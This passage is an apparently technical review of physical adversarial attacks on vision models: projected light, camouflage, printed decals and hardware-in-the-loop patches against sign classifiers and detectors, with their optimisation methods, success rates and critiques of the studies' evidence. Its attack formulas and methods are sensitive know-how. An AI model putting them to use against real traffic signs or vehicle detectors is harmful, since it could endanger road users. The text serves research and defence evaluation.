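In *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) presented EvilEye, an attack that shows coloured dots on a transparent display close to a camera. The display is too near for the lens to focus on it, so light from one screen pixel spreads over many image pixels. Because a map that treats each pixel separately cannot predict this blur, they trained a U-Net, a type of convolutional network that earlier attacks had used as a proxy for image processing.

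They displayed 10,000 random dot patterns, photographing the scene with the pattern on and off. Subtracting the second photograph from the first gives the target image q, which contains only the light the pattern added. The training loss is

(1 − a) MSE(D(p), q) + a LPIPS(D(p), q).

MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values, which keeps the colours close. LPIPS compares the features that a trained vision network extracts from the two images, which helps preserve shapes. The paper gives a = 0.0004, but its published losses are consistent with a = 0.0001.

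The table shows the accuracy of the U-Net and two alternatives of similar size, with the mean squared error converted to typical errors in levels out of 255.

| Map | Typical error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 3.6 | 0.92 |
| Simpler convolutional network | 9.6 | 0.83 |
| Network without convolution | 24 | 0.58 |

This is strong evidence that the structure of the network matters for a blurred pattern. The accuracy may be lower for actual attacks, because the training patterns had 10, 30 or 50 randomly placed dots, while the attack patterns had 100 dots in optimised positions. Optimisation can also lead to patterns where the map is wrong, as it can with an ISP proxy.

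Han and colleagues tested the attack on miniature traffic signs at correspondingly short distances. The table shows the share of video frames that a ResNet-50 classifier mislabelled, without a defence and after it was trained on images with adversarial patches.

| Ambient light | No defence | Trained on patched images |
|---|---|---|
| 120 to 300 lux | 100% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 100% | 75.3% |
| 1,500 lux | 92.7% | 26.1% |
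| 3,000 lux | 88.7% | 34.3% |

The attack tolerates much more light than the projections of Lovisotto and colleagues, which fooled one of their classifiers in only about 13% of frames at 600 lux. The display's light goes almost directly into the lens instead of spreading over a distant sign. Object detectors were harder to fool in bright light, but outdoors the attack still fooled them almost every time at up to 600 lux.

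Han and colleagues achieved over 80% success at 60,000 lux, but in direct sunlight they placed a filter in front of the display that blocked about 90% of the light from the scene and none from the display. The scene therefore reached the lens about as bright as one at 6,000 lux. They also fixed the camera's exposure in all the tests. With automatic exposure, a brighter scene would make the camera darken the added pattern too, so the attack might weaken sooner as the light increases.

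Training on patched images offered no protection in dim light, where the display's pattern is strongest relative to the scene. Han and colleagues suggest that this training matches the attack poorly, because a patch covers part of the image while the display adds light to it. Training on images with added light, generated by a map like D, would test this defence more directly.

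## Optimising through the model or on the hardware

A fitted channel model lets an attacker improve a pattern without photographing every version of it. Instead of computing the loss on the digital sum x + p, the attacker computes it on the predicted pixels and looks for the pattern that minimises

L(f(T(p, x)), t).

The loss L falls as the output of the classifier f gets closer to the chosen class t. The attacker can instead do without a channel model, projecting each version of the pattern and photographing the result. This gives real pixels, but the attacker needs time, a clear view and a target that stays still.

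### How a gradient passes through the channel

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the projector's input is

∂L/∂p = Jᵀ ∂L/∂y.

The last factor comes from the classifier and gives the effect of each perceived pixel on the loss. J contains the channel's slopes, which are the changes in each perceived pixel per unit of projector input. For OPAD's equation, J is V multiplied by M′(p), the slopes of the response curves.

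A colour that the channel transmits poorly therefore gets a small gradient. In *GhostImage*, the channel transmits blue better than red or green, and the optimised patterns were tinted blue, as Man and colleagues expected from their model.

Suppose a projector has the S-shaped response from *GhostImage* at half lamp power. In one colour channel of one pixel, the perceived value is y = 0.2 + 0.5 M(p), and the score of the chosen class rises by 4 for each unit of y.

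| Input p | Emitted light M(p) | Slope M′(p) | Change in score per unit of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The classifier is equally sensitive in all three rows, but the gradient at full input is less than a twentieth of the gradient at 0.5. The small gradient is accurate if more light would help the attack, because the projector can add almost none, but it is misleading if less light would help. Lowering the input from 1 to 0.5 would halve the light, but the gradient at 1 barely reflects that, so the optimisation may leave the pixel unchanged.

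Where the projector or camera clips, the slope of its response is zero and the gradient gives no direction. The slope of a p^2.2 response also falls to zero at black, so a pattern that starts from black would never change. Some attacks use only the sign of the gradient, which solves the problem of small slopes but not of zero ones.

### Staying within the projector's range

OPAD avoids the flat parts of the curve by calculating the gradient with respect to the perceived pixels instead of the projector's input. Any standard digital attack can supply the next step, y_step. Gnanasambandam and colleagues then bring the result back into the achievable set:

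y_new = T(clip(T⁻¹(y_step))).

They invert the channel to find the required input, clip that input to the permitted range, and map it forward again.

The invented red surface from the section on the projector response has the perceived colour (0.29, 0.08, 0.08) under mid-grey light. If an attack step adds 0.10 to green, inverting the channel gives the emitted light (0.12, 1.34, −0.19), with green above 1 and blue below 0. Clipping changes this to (0.12, 1, 0), and mapping that forward through the channel gives the colour (0.27, 0.15, 0.08). Green has risen by 0.07 instead of 0.10, and red has dropped by 0.02. The next attack step starts from this colour, so the optimisation can compensate at other pixels.

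Clipping always gives an achievable colour, but not always the closest one. Here, slightly more red light would bring red back to 0.29 and leave the other two values almost unchanged. Gnanasambandam and colleagues accept this in exchange for speed. V is a small matrix and M a lookup table, so an iteration takes about as long as in a digital attack. When they left out the clipping in a one-step attack on a cardigan, the result contained colours the projector could not produce.

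Man and colleagues discourage negative light with a penalty instead of clipping it. With their settings, the penalty for a pattern value p is

R(p) = 0.33 e^(−8p) + 1.32 e^(2p) − 1.65.

(The paper's formula has a sign error, corrected here, that moves the minimum from zero to about 0.28.) The penalty R is 16.8 at −0.5 and 1.9 at 0.5, so it penalises large negative values much more heavily. The difference is small near zero, where R is 0.17 at −0.1 and 0.11 at 0.1. The optimisation minimises R plus a constant times the loss, so a slightly negative value can remain if it helps the attack enough. The projector would then show zero there, which the optimisation did not account for. Clipping prevents this, but the penalty is easier to combine with a standard optimiser and also keeps the pattern dim, which reduces the power the attack needs.

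### Averaging over noise or over conditions

Man and colleagues also allow for random variation in the captured pixels. They simulate the same pattern K times with different Gaussian noise and average the classifier's raw score Z_i for each class:

Z̄_i = (1/K) Σ_j Z_i(y_j)

L = max(−κ, max_(i≠t) Z̄_i − Z̄_t).

The loss falls until the chosen class leads every other class by κ on average. If the lead has a standard deviation of 3 across captures, an average lead of 3 fails in about 16% of captures, and an average lead of 6 fails in about 2%. Computing a pattern took about 10 seconds on a graphics card, or 30 seconds for patterns made of 2 by 2 blocks, which have fewer values to adjust.

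Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the same idea for a much wider range of conditions. The attacker samples N conditions c, such as viewing angles, distances and light levels, and minimises the average loss:

(1/N) Σ_c L(f(T_c(p, x)), t).

The noise in *GhostImage* varies narrowly around one fitted channel, while EOT usually covers a broad range of variation that the attacker chooses without measuring the scene.

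Each approach has a drawback, as a simple example shows. Suppose a pattern value p adds a·p to a perceived pixel, where a depends on the light and the surface, and the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class only if this amount is between 0.08 and 0.12. An attacker who has measured a = 0.5 picks p = 0.2, and the attack works as long as a stays between 0.4 and 0.6. An attacker who knows only that a lies between 0.25 and 1 does best on average with p = 0.12, which works for 44% of the possible values (from 0.67 to 1) but fails at the true value of 0.5.

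The precise model therefore works better when the attack needs a narrow range of perceived colours and the scene stays as it was during calibration. If a change in the light lowers a to 0.3, the first attacker's pattern fails too. Averaging is safer if the conditions will change or if a wide range of perceived colours would work, as in many untargeted attacks.

The experiments roughly agree with this. OPAD's detailed colour model beat a single colour correction in targeted attacks on a book, whereas Man and colleagues had less success when they used their laboratory model outdoors. Their noise averaging did not help, because it varied the pixels around the laboratory prediction but not the daylight. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised their patterns over random changes in brightness, and the patterns still worked on a road.

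Some precise patterns tolerate changes in the camera, though. Gnanasambandam and colleagues computed an attack on a metal stop sign for one camera setting, without averaging over others. It still worked at between a quarter and twice the calibrated sensitivity. Another pattern still worked after a 30-degree change in the camera's position and failed only when the camera zoomed far out. These tests used one sign and probably one pattern each, so they show that such tolerance is possible but not how common it is.

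An attacker can also combine the two approaches by fitting a model and averaging only over the remaining uncertainty. In the example, repeated measurements might show that a varies between 0.45 and 0.55, and p = 0.2 works throughout that range.

### When a good average hides failures

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that EOT has a weakness even when the sampled conditions are realistic. The paper studies camouflage that hides a car from object detectors. Three earlier methods based on EOT failed at similar combinations of viewing direction and height, whatever the camouflage pattern. The paper attributes this to the car's shape and its uncamouflaged parts, which make some views hard to attack. EOT can produce an attack that fails in these views if it does well in the others.

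For example, with camouflage A, the detector's confidence is 0.1 in nine conditions and 0.9 in the tenth. With camouflage B, it is 0.25 in all ten. The averages are 0.18 and 0.25, so EOT would select A, although the detector would still find the car easily in the tenth condition.

Lou and colleagues would ideally minimise the worst loss, but finding the worst condition at every step takes too long. Their method divides the conditions into q groups and keeps a difficulty score s_i for each. After testing a condition, it moves the score halfway towards the current loss. It then chooses the next condition with the probability

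P_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ).

Difficult conditions therefore come up more often. All scores start at 10. If the first test of a condition gives a loss of 0.5, its score falls to 5.25, and with τ = 1 an untested condition becomes about 115 times as likely to come up as the tested one. So the method tries nearly every condition before it concentrates on the difficult ones.

If the scores matched the current losses, this sampling would on average minimise

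τ log Σ_i exp(L_i/τ),

which is never lower than the worst loss and at most τ log q above it. Lou and colleagues prove this equivalence, but the proof uses the current losses in place of the running scores, so it is only approximate for the actual method.

The temperature τ sets how much weight the worst case gets. With τ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.90 for A and 0.48 for B, so minimising it selects B. With τ = 1, the value Lou and colleagues used, it gives 2.52 for A and 2.55 for B, so minimising it still selects A. If their loss for each condition is a single confidence between 0 and 1, the objective is closer to an average than the paper's description suggests.

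In simulation, they tested each method on 4,320 images covering six kinds of weather, four distances and many viewing angles. They measured average precision, which combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Lower values mean a stronger attack. Across six detectors, average precision was 0.07 for R-PGA and 0.14 for the best earlier method. Removing R-PGA's new objective, the search for hard conditions, raised it to 0.10. Removing the simulator's ability to change the lighting on the car raised it to 0.13, so the better simulator apparently contributed more than the new objective.

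An average over conditions is also the wrong measure for a method meant to remove failures in individual conditions. Lou and colleagues plot loss against viewing direction, and R-PGA's loss varies less than that of other methods. But each point is an average over weather, distances and detectors, which can also hide failures. The other methods also used different simulators from R-PGA, so the new objective may not be what made the loss flatter.

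For the physical test, they applied the camouflage as stickers to a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs per method. The table gives the average precision of one detector, YOLOv3.

| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
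| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

R-PGA was the strongest attack at every light level. Lou and colleagues treat RAUCA-E2E as the best competitor and report a lead of 0.06, but ACTIVE had a lower average, so the lead over the best competitor is 0.04. R-PGA was no more consistent than ACTIVE. Its results differed by 0.18 between normal and low light, and ACTIVE's differed by 0.15. The experiment suggests that R-PGA is a stronger attack on average, but gives little evidence that it removes the failures it was designed to fix.

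Wei and colleagues provide better evidence for searching out hard conditions. Their camera-agnostic patch improved when they searched for unfavourable camera settings but not when they sampled settings at random.

### Learning on the hardware

PAPLA, the method of Biton and colleagues, needs no channel model. It projects a patch onto the object, photographs the scene, runs the detector on the photograph, updates the patch and repeats. The real projector, surface and camera replace T, so there is no prediction error.

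The photograph shows what the channel did to one pattern, but not how the result would change with another. An attacker who knows the detector can calculate ∂L/∂y from the photograph, but J remains unknown. PAPLA takes its updates from existing digital attacks, which presumably treat a change in the projected pixel as an equal change in the perceived one:

p_(k+1) = p_k − a ∂L/∂y,

where a is the step size. This often moves the pattern in the right direction, because more projected green usually means more perceived green. On a strongly coloured surface the steps may be too small or affect the wrong colours, and the loop has to correct this over many rounds.

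Biton and colleagues compared PAPLA with digitally optimised patches printed as stickers. Both methods used DPatch, an existing attack, against YOLOv3. The objects were indoors and included a model car 33 cm long. The table shows the detector's confidence that the object was present, which was close to 1 for most objects without a patch.

| Object | Printed patch | PAPLA, one lens | PAPLA, higher of two lenses |
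|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

PAPLA was much stronger than the printed patches for all four objects. The last column uses both lenses of a stereo camera and takes the higher confidence. Taking the higher of two values would raise the confidence anyway, but an increase from 0.16 to 0.59 suggests that the pattern depended heavily on the exact viewpoint, which is the risk of learning from a single real setting. Biton and colleagues used the same camera for learning and testing, so the results do not show whether the patterns would fool another one.

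The comparison doesn't show that learning on the hardware is better than using a channel model. The printed patches had no correction for the printer or the camera, and used ink instead of light. PAPLA also changed the images far more, with an average L2 distance of about 26,300 from the clean image, compared with 6,600 for the printed patches. A fairer test would use the same projector to show patterns from PAPLA, a fitted channel model and an ordinary digital attack. Adding a random pattern of equal brightness would show how much of the effect comes from the light alone.

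Learning does not remove the limits that the projector's brightness and the surface's colour place on the achievable set. In a test on six ceramic cups, PAPLA reduced the detector's confidence by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only 78% on green, 46% on orange and 45% on blue. In 81 runs on the model car, the brightest of three projectors achieved a median reduction of 30% and the dimmest 7%.

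Distance mattered most in those runs, with a median reduction of less than 1% at half a metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. The detector was probably already close to failing at 1.5 metres, because beyond that distance it could not find the car even without a patch. The larger reduction may therefore not mean that distance helps the attack.

Outdoors, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. These are the final values from one run per object. Because confidence fluctuated during learning instead of falling steadily, they may be partly luck. Repeated captures of the finished pattern would give a more reliable figure.

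Noise hampers any method that has to compare real captures. Suppose a change to the pattern lowers the confidence by 0.01, and repeated captures of the same pattern vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. Comparing one capture from before the change with one from after would identify the better pattern only about 56% of the time. Averaging 100 captures of each would raise this to about 92%. Calculating a gradient from each photograph avoids such comparisons, but noise still disturbs the gradient's direction.

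Biton and colleagues do not report how many captures PAPLA needs. They used DPatch, whose default settings allow up to 1,000 updates. At one capture per update and half a second per capture, 1,000 updates would take about eight minutes for one pattern. OPAD needs six colour images per scene, plus the alignment, and Huang and Ling's neural simulator needs 500 images. Both methods can reuse their images for any number of target classes and classifiers, whereas PAPLA starts again for each new pattern.

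The object must have a surface suitable for projection and stay still throughout the process, and anyone nearby can see the pattern change. Biton and colleagues recommend printed patches for moving objects and for hollow ones such as bicycles. The method therefore seems more useful for measuring what a real projector can do under controlled conditions than as a general replacement for channel models.

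### Training and testing a defence

Defenders can use the same models to simulate attacked images without photographing real attacks. Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest adjusting OPAD's parameters until they reproduce a given environment, then using the model to analyse classifiers and defences. Defenders can also tell from the model when no permitted setting reproduces the environment.

Adversarial training goes further and includes such images in the classifier's training. For classifier parameters θ, it minimises the average over the training images x of

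max_p L(f_θ(T(p, x)), t_true).

The inner maximisation finds the permitted pattern that is most harmful to the current classifier, and training then teaches the classifier to give the correct label despite that pattern. With a channel model for projected light, the training images contain colours that a projector can produce.

Lovisotto and colleagues report that an adaptive defender using adversarial learning stopped up to 80% of their attacks on stop signs, even in conditions that favoured the attacker. The defence also made the system less accurate when there was no attack.

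Even a small loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh the benefit of a defence when attacks are rare. For example, if the defence stopped 80% of otherwise successful attacks but mislabelled one additional ordinary sign in 100, about one sign in 80 would have to be under attack for it to prevent as many errors as it caused. The number of errors is not enough to decide whether the defence is worthwhile, because a missed stop sign can be much more dangerous than most other errors.

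Lovisotto and colleagues tested their projections against SentiNet, a defence made for printed patches. SentiNet looks for a small region that dominates the classifier's decision and also causes errors when pasted into other images. The projections spread over the whole sign and evaded SentiNet more than 95% of the time.

Defenders need broader channel models than attackers do. An attacker can calibrate for one sign on one evening, but a classifier has to withstand projectors, surfaces and light levels that its developers have never measured. Training on a single fitted channel could leave it vulnerable to all the others. However, developers can measure their own camera's noise and processing precisely, so they only need to vary the parts of the channel outside the camera. They should also test the finished classifier on new patterns optimised against it, because resistance to the patterns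 used in training is little evidence that it will withstand an attacker who optimises against the defence itself.

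## How much of the digital-to-physical gap the models explain

Measuring how much of the gap a channel model explains takes three success rates for the same patterns: digital, emulated and captured. The main studies of projected light each leave out at least one. (*AdvScene*, which compared pasted, rendered and photographed patches, is an exception for printed patterns.)

| Study and attack | Digital | Emulated | Captured |
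|---|---|---|---|
| Man and colleagues, creating a sign at 1 m, no channel model | 98% | – | 41% |
| The same attack at 5 m | 14% | – | 10% |
| Creating a sign at 1 m, with channel model and optimisation | – | 100% | 100% |
| Gnanasambandam and colleagues, one colour correction for the whole scene | – | – | 3 of 15 |
| The same attack with colour mixing fitted at every pixel | – | – | 10 of 15 |
| Biton and colleagues, YOLOv3's confidence (0.96 without a patch) | 0.55 | – | 0.88 |
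| Shrestha and colleagues, printed decal on vehicles seen from above | – | 12.1% | No successes, upper limit 13.3% |

No row allows the full subtraction, so the studies can only put limits on the share that a model explains.

### Resolution loss and channel loss in GhostImage

The simple attack by Man and colleagues projects a shrunken picture of the desired sign without correction. The table gives results for creating a sign on an empty background and for altering a real one.

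| Distance | Creating: digital | Creating: captured | Altering: digital | Altering: captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 m | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 m | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
| 4 m | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| 5 m | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

The digital images contain the same shrunken picture, so the rates fall down each digital column because resolution is lost. The channel causes the difference between the digital and captured rates, which for creating a sign is 57 percentage points at one metre and 4 at five.

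The channel probably reduces the attack's success by about the same proportion at four metres as at one, even though the gap between the digital and captured rates shrinks from 57 points to 21. At each of the first four distances, the captured rate for creating a sign is between 37% and 43% of the digital rate, so the channel seems to remove about three fifths of the success that remains after the loss of resolution.

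At five metres the comparison is close to meaningless. The creation attacks targeted each of the classifier's eight sign classes, so 12.5% would succeed if the classifier gave every blurred ghost the same label. The digital rate of 14% and the captured rate of 10% are both close to that. The classifier usually still labels a real sign correctly when an unreadable ghost is on top of it, which may be why the captured rate for altering signs falls to zero.

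The digital images also include a crude form of automatic exposure. Man and colleagues divided the sum of scene and pattern by its largest value, so a bright pattern darkens the sign beneath it. Without this division, the digital rates and the gap could differ.

### Two improvements at once

With the channel model, Man and colleagues created the desired sign in every emulated case at all five distances. In the captured cases at one metre, the success rate apparently rose from 41% to 100%. But the improved attack also used the classifier's parameters to compute an optimal pattern, whereas the simple attack just projected a picture of the sign, so the gain comes from the two changes together.

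The digital success rates limit how much of the gain the channel model could have produced alone, because even a perfect correction could only make the captured ghost look like the shrunken digital image. At one metre, this could raise the success rate from 41% to about 98%, so the model might account for nearly all of the gain or very little of it. At five metres, it could raise the rate only from 10% to 14%. The emulated rate of 100% at that distance must therefore come almost entirely from the optimisation, which found patterns of 2 by 2 blocks that the classifier labels as signs although they look nothing like signs.

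The same reasoning applies to altering a sign at four metres. Man and colleagues plot the captured rate for the improved attack but don't give the number. They describe their outdoor rates of 51% and 42.9% as 30% lower, which puts the laboratory rate between about 61% and 81%, depending on whether they mean percentage points or a relative drop. A perfect channel correction of the simple attack would have reached only 28%, so the optimisation added at least 33 percentage points.

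Agreement between the emulated and captured rates is also weak evidence for the model when both are 100%, because slightly wrong colours may not change any label. At longer distances, the captured rate for creating signs fell somewhat while the emulated rate stayed at 100%, so the model explains none of that decline. To alter a sign, the ghost must also line up with it. Man and colleagues say that their alignment was imperfect, and the emulation doesn't include this error.

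Man and colleagues compare only the overall success rates, but their emulated results for altering signs with 8 by 8 blocks would allow a stricter test. The average success rate in emulation was 75%. Of the 56 possible changes from one sign to another, 40 always worked, 14 never did, and only two had a rate in between. Five of the 14 failures had the school sign as their target. These predictions could be checked pair by pair against captured images. If 75% of the pairs also worked in front of the camera, but which ones worked was unrelated to the predictions, the two sets of results would still agree for 62.5% of the pairs. A model that captures the channel well should do much better than that.

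### What the OPAD comparison isolates

In Gnanasambandam and colleagues' attacks on a book, successes rose from 3 to 10 out of 15 when only the calibration changed. Both versions have a channel model, so the experiment tests the value of fitting colour mixing at every pixel. Testing the value of modelling itself would require a third version that sends the digital pattern without correction, and they do not report a success rate for that.

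The share of the gap that the detailed model closed is also unknown, because there is no digital success rate for the 15 targets. The model would have closed 58% of the gap if all 15 had worked digitally (from 12 failures to 5), and 78% if only 12 had (from 9 to 2).

Five of the targets listed in the supplement failed with both calibrations: a sea lion, an academic gown, a cliff dwelling, a claw and a microphone. Running the classifier on the predicted images would help explain why. If the predicted image also fails, the target probably needs colours outside the achievable set, and no calibration would help. If the predicted image works, the fitted model is wrong somewhere.

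Accuracy matters in this experiment because the patterns are faint. In a related example with the book, the captured image differed from the unaltered one by an average of 3.6 levels out of 255. The colour model of Lovisotto and colleagues was off by up to about 2.5 levels on its own calibration colours. An error of that size could spoil such a faint pattern but would barely matter for a bright projection that covers a sign.

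### Printed patches without a colour model

Biton and colleagues measured the gap for printed patches before they introduced PAPLA, their method for learning on the hardware. They optimised patches digitally for five objects, pasted them into images, then printed the same patches on an industrial printer and photographed them. The table gives YOLOv3's confidence that the object was present.

| Object | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
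|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The digital patches lowered average confidence by 0.41 and the printed ones by 0.08, so about four fifths of the effect disappeared. For Faster R-CNN, another detector, the digital patches lowered the average from 0.98 to 0.77 and the printed ones lowered it to 0.93, again a loss of roughly four fifths.

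YOLOv3's average drop in confidence with printed patches came from the cup, whose confidence fell by 0.39. Confidence fell by a total of 0.05 for the car, stop sign and bottle and rose by 0.06 for the plant, so the patches had almost no average effect on these four objects.

Confidence scores also make the digital attack look stronger than it was. If a detection counts only when its confidence is at least 0.5, the digital patches hid two of the five objects from YOLOv3 and none from Faster R-CNN. The printed patches hid none from either, so the gap in success rate is 2 out of 10. A weak digital attack can fail after losing only a little strength in printing, and a stronger one might have survived better.

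Biton and colleagues' results support the claim that patches optimised without any correction for the printer or camera often stop working. The results don't establish their broader conclusion that the patches have to be learned in the physical world, because a colour map might have recovered much of the loss or very little. In the face recognition study by Zheng and colleagues, such a map accounted for only about 8% of the sticker's total effect. TRAP, the attack on robot models, has no uncalibrated physical test for comparison.

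### The printed decal and its upper limit

In the aerial study by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal had a simulated success rate of 12.1%, and none of the physical trials succeeded. This looks like a total loss, but they deliberately report it as an upper limit. With no successes in n trials, the exact limit is

1 − α^(1/n),

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A limit of 13.3% corresponds to 21 trials. If the true physical rate were 12.1%, the same as in simulation, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time. The result hints at a gap but cannot establish one.

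Three more failures would have excluded the simulated rate at the same confidence level, because 24 failures in a row give an upper limit of 11.7%. This calculation assumes the trials are independent, but repeated photographs of the same vehicle are not. Showing that the rate had fallen by half, rather than to zero, would take hundreds of trials.

The physical test also differed from the simulation in other ways. Shrestha and colleagues applied small decals to die-cast model cars and photographed each car with and without the decal from the same position. A model car appears the same size in the image as a full-size car if the camera distance is scaled down by the same factor as the car. They had planned to recover the camera position from a printed frame of markers, but someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly, so they estimated the distance from the known length of each car. Shrestha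 and colleagues cite two earlier studies of overhead detectors that found physical attacks much weaker or harder to carry out than digital ones, and another in which the attack still worked physically.

### When one pattern has to work everywhere

Some apparent channel loss can come from requiring one physical pattern to work in many images. Shrestha and colleagues tested this in simulation, with 24 views of vehicles from directly or almost directly above. They either optimised a new decal for each image or used one decal for all vehicles, with and without the printing constraints.

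| Decal | Any pixel values | Printable |
|---|---|---|
| One for each image | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| One for all vehicles | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The printing constraints reduced the shared decal's successes from 14 to 10. Using one decal for every vehicle instead of a separate decal for each reduced successes by 10 with free pixels and by 14 with printable ones. The separate decals also had an easier test, because the researchers scored each one on the same image they had used to optimise it and left out the random variation in printing and lighting. Still, anyone who compares a digital attack on one image with a printed patch photographed from many angles would attribute to the channel a loss that has little to do with colour or blur.

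On the full set of test images, the gap between the shared decals was larger. The decal with free pixels succeeded in 26.5% of cases and the printable decal in 12.7%. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded in 8.2%, so covering part of the vehicle may account for much of the printable decal's effect.

### New lighting, cameras and viewpoints

A model that explains the gap in one laboratory may not explain it elsewhere. When Man and colleagues reused their laboratory model outdoors, the success rates for altering signs were 0% at noon, 51% at dusk and 42.9% at night.

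The overall success rate at night is exactly three sevenths. In these experiments the attack had seven possible target signs for a stop sign, and Man and colleagues list three of them as successful every time, both at dusk and at night. If the overall rate covers only the stop sign, the other four targets probably never worked at night, and one or two of them worked occasionally at dusk. The attack would then work every time for some targets and rarely or never for others, rather than about half the time for each. The difference between dusk and night would depend on a few borderline targets, so it would be weak evidence of how well the model transfers between light levels.

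On the second camera, also without refitting, the rates for creating a sign were 75% at one metre, 46.25% at two, 33.75% at three and 12.5% at four. These rates are consistent with 80 attempts per distance, with 60, 37, 27 and 10 successes. The rate at four metres equals the one in eight that a constant label would produce, so it is no evidence that the attack still worked.

The reused model is only one possible cause of the drop, because the second camera's lens and exposure also differed. Its ghost also contained fewer projector pixels, but this is a less convincing cause, since the emulated rate on the first camera was 100% even with 2 by 2 blocks. Refitting the model to the second camera and repeating the test would separate the effect of wrong parameters from that of the hardware.

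The stop-sign patterns of Gnanasambandam and colleagues still worked when the camera's sensitivity (from ISO 200 to 1,600) and viewpoint changed, but these are fairly easy tests. Changing the sensitivity brightens or darkens the sign and the projected pattern by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same until pixels start to clip. Stronger daylight is a harder test because it brightens the sign without brightening the pattern. Changes in viewpoint are easier to handle with a flat sign because all of its parts shift and shrink in a similar way.

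Lovisotto and colleagues fitted their model with a webcam but measured all their success rates with a phone camera. In dim light, the change of camera did little to weaken the attack. At 120 lux, the detectors YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN missed the stop sign in 100% and 97.1% of frames, respectively.

At 600 lux, the detectors missed it in only 17.8% and 0.4% of frames. Lovisotto and colleagues refitted the model at each light level, so the decline did not come from applying a model fitted at one level to another.

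They do not report emulated success rates, but their optimisation results imply a minimum. For a sign classifier, the loss is the sum of the stop-sign probabilities over 20 simulated images, plus terms that keep the pattern faint and smooth. The final loss for Gtsrb-CNN at 300 lux was 0.89, so the average probability was at most 0.045. No more than 9% of the images could have reached the detection threshold of 0.5, because a larger share would have raised the average above 0.045. The emulated success rate was therefore at least 91%.

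The captured rate was 56.5% in one of the paper's tables and 48.0% in another, so the simulation overestimated the attack by at least 34 percentage points. Colour prediction is probably not the cause, because the average error on the calibration colours was below two levels out of 255. The phone may have exposed the scene differently from the webcam, or the film may have included sizes and angles outside the simulated range. The same colour model gave a good forecast for Lisa-CNN at the same light level, where the minimum emulated rate was 90% and the captured rate was almost 100%.

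### Few objects and old classifiers

The number of photographs or video frames makes many of these results look more precise than they are. Lovisotto and colleagues tested at least 3,438 frames for each pattern, but their main results all come from one stop sign. Gnanasambandam and colleagues compared calibrations on one book, and even for that book the 95% intervals are wide (38% to 88% for the detailed model and 4% to 48% for the simple one). Shrestha and colleagues simulated decals in 2,534 views of only three vehicles. They estimate uncertainty by resampling the three vehicles with replacement, so one sample in nine contains the same vehicle three times.

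VGG-16, ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 are old models, dating from 2014 to 2018. The sign classifier in *GhostImage* learned its eight classes from only about 510 images, so it may fail on a blurred or tinted sign that a better one would recognise. Such failures would affect the size of the measured gap, because in the simple attack the classifier has to recognise the projected sign.

Google's Vision service, which Lovisotto and colleagues tested around 2020, is the closest thing to a commercial system in these studies. At 120 lux, it missed the sign in every submitted frame when the pattern was made for YOLOv3 or Mask R-CNN. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 16% to 24% of frames, whichever of the four networks the pattern was made for. These rates are so similar that they may be close to the service's miss rate without an attack, but the comparison has no control for these frames.

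There is little recent evidence on models that combine images and language. Shrestha and colleagues tested CLIPSeg, which marks the part of an image that matches a text prompt. In simulation, their printable decal made it fail on 43% of vehicles for the prompt "a car" and 42% for "a parked car". An ordinary decal of the same size caused failures on 33% and 37%, so the optimised pattern added only 10 and 5 percentage points. The prompt affected the baseline as well as the attack's effect. With "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg found no vehicle even in the clean images, so the attack's effect could not be measured.

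TRAP covers robots that follow written instructions, but neither it nor the decal study compares digital, emulated and captured success for the same pattern on such a model. Results from classifiers that receive a sign as a 32 by 32 pixel image are a poor substitute. A model that takes much larger images can respond to finer detail, which the channel is more likely to destroy, but it also receives more information about the real object. Free-text answers add further variation, so a test would need several questions and repeated answers for each photograph.

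### An ablation for each stage

*GhostImage* reports results only for the shrunken picture without the channel model and the optimised pattern with it, so they don't separate the effect of the model from that of the optimisation. Separating the two would require testing both the picture and the pattern at every distance, each with and without the model. For the picture, the model would adjust the projected colours so that the ghost looks as much like the picture as possible. The two missing versions would also show whether either the model or the optimisation makes the other more effective.

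Researchers could isolate the effect of a single stage by computing new patterns with a model that omits it and capturing them alongside patterns from the full model.

| Stage | Simplified model | Check with the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Projector response | Light is proportional to the input | Measure the light at several input levels |
| Colour mixing | One matrix for the whole scene | Project single colours onto different surfaces |
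| Automatic exposure | No dimming | Repeat the captures with fixed exposure |
| Blur | Sharp edges between blocks | Compare coarse and fine patterns |
| Sensor noise | No random variation | Average many frames of each pattern |
| Image processing | Fixed colour conversion only | Compare RAW data with finished images |

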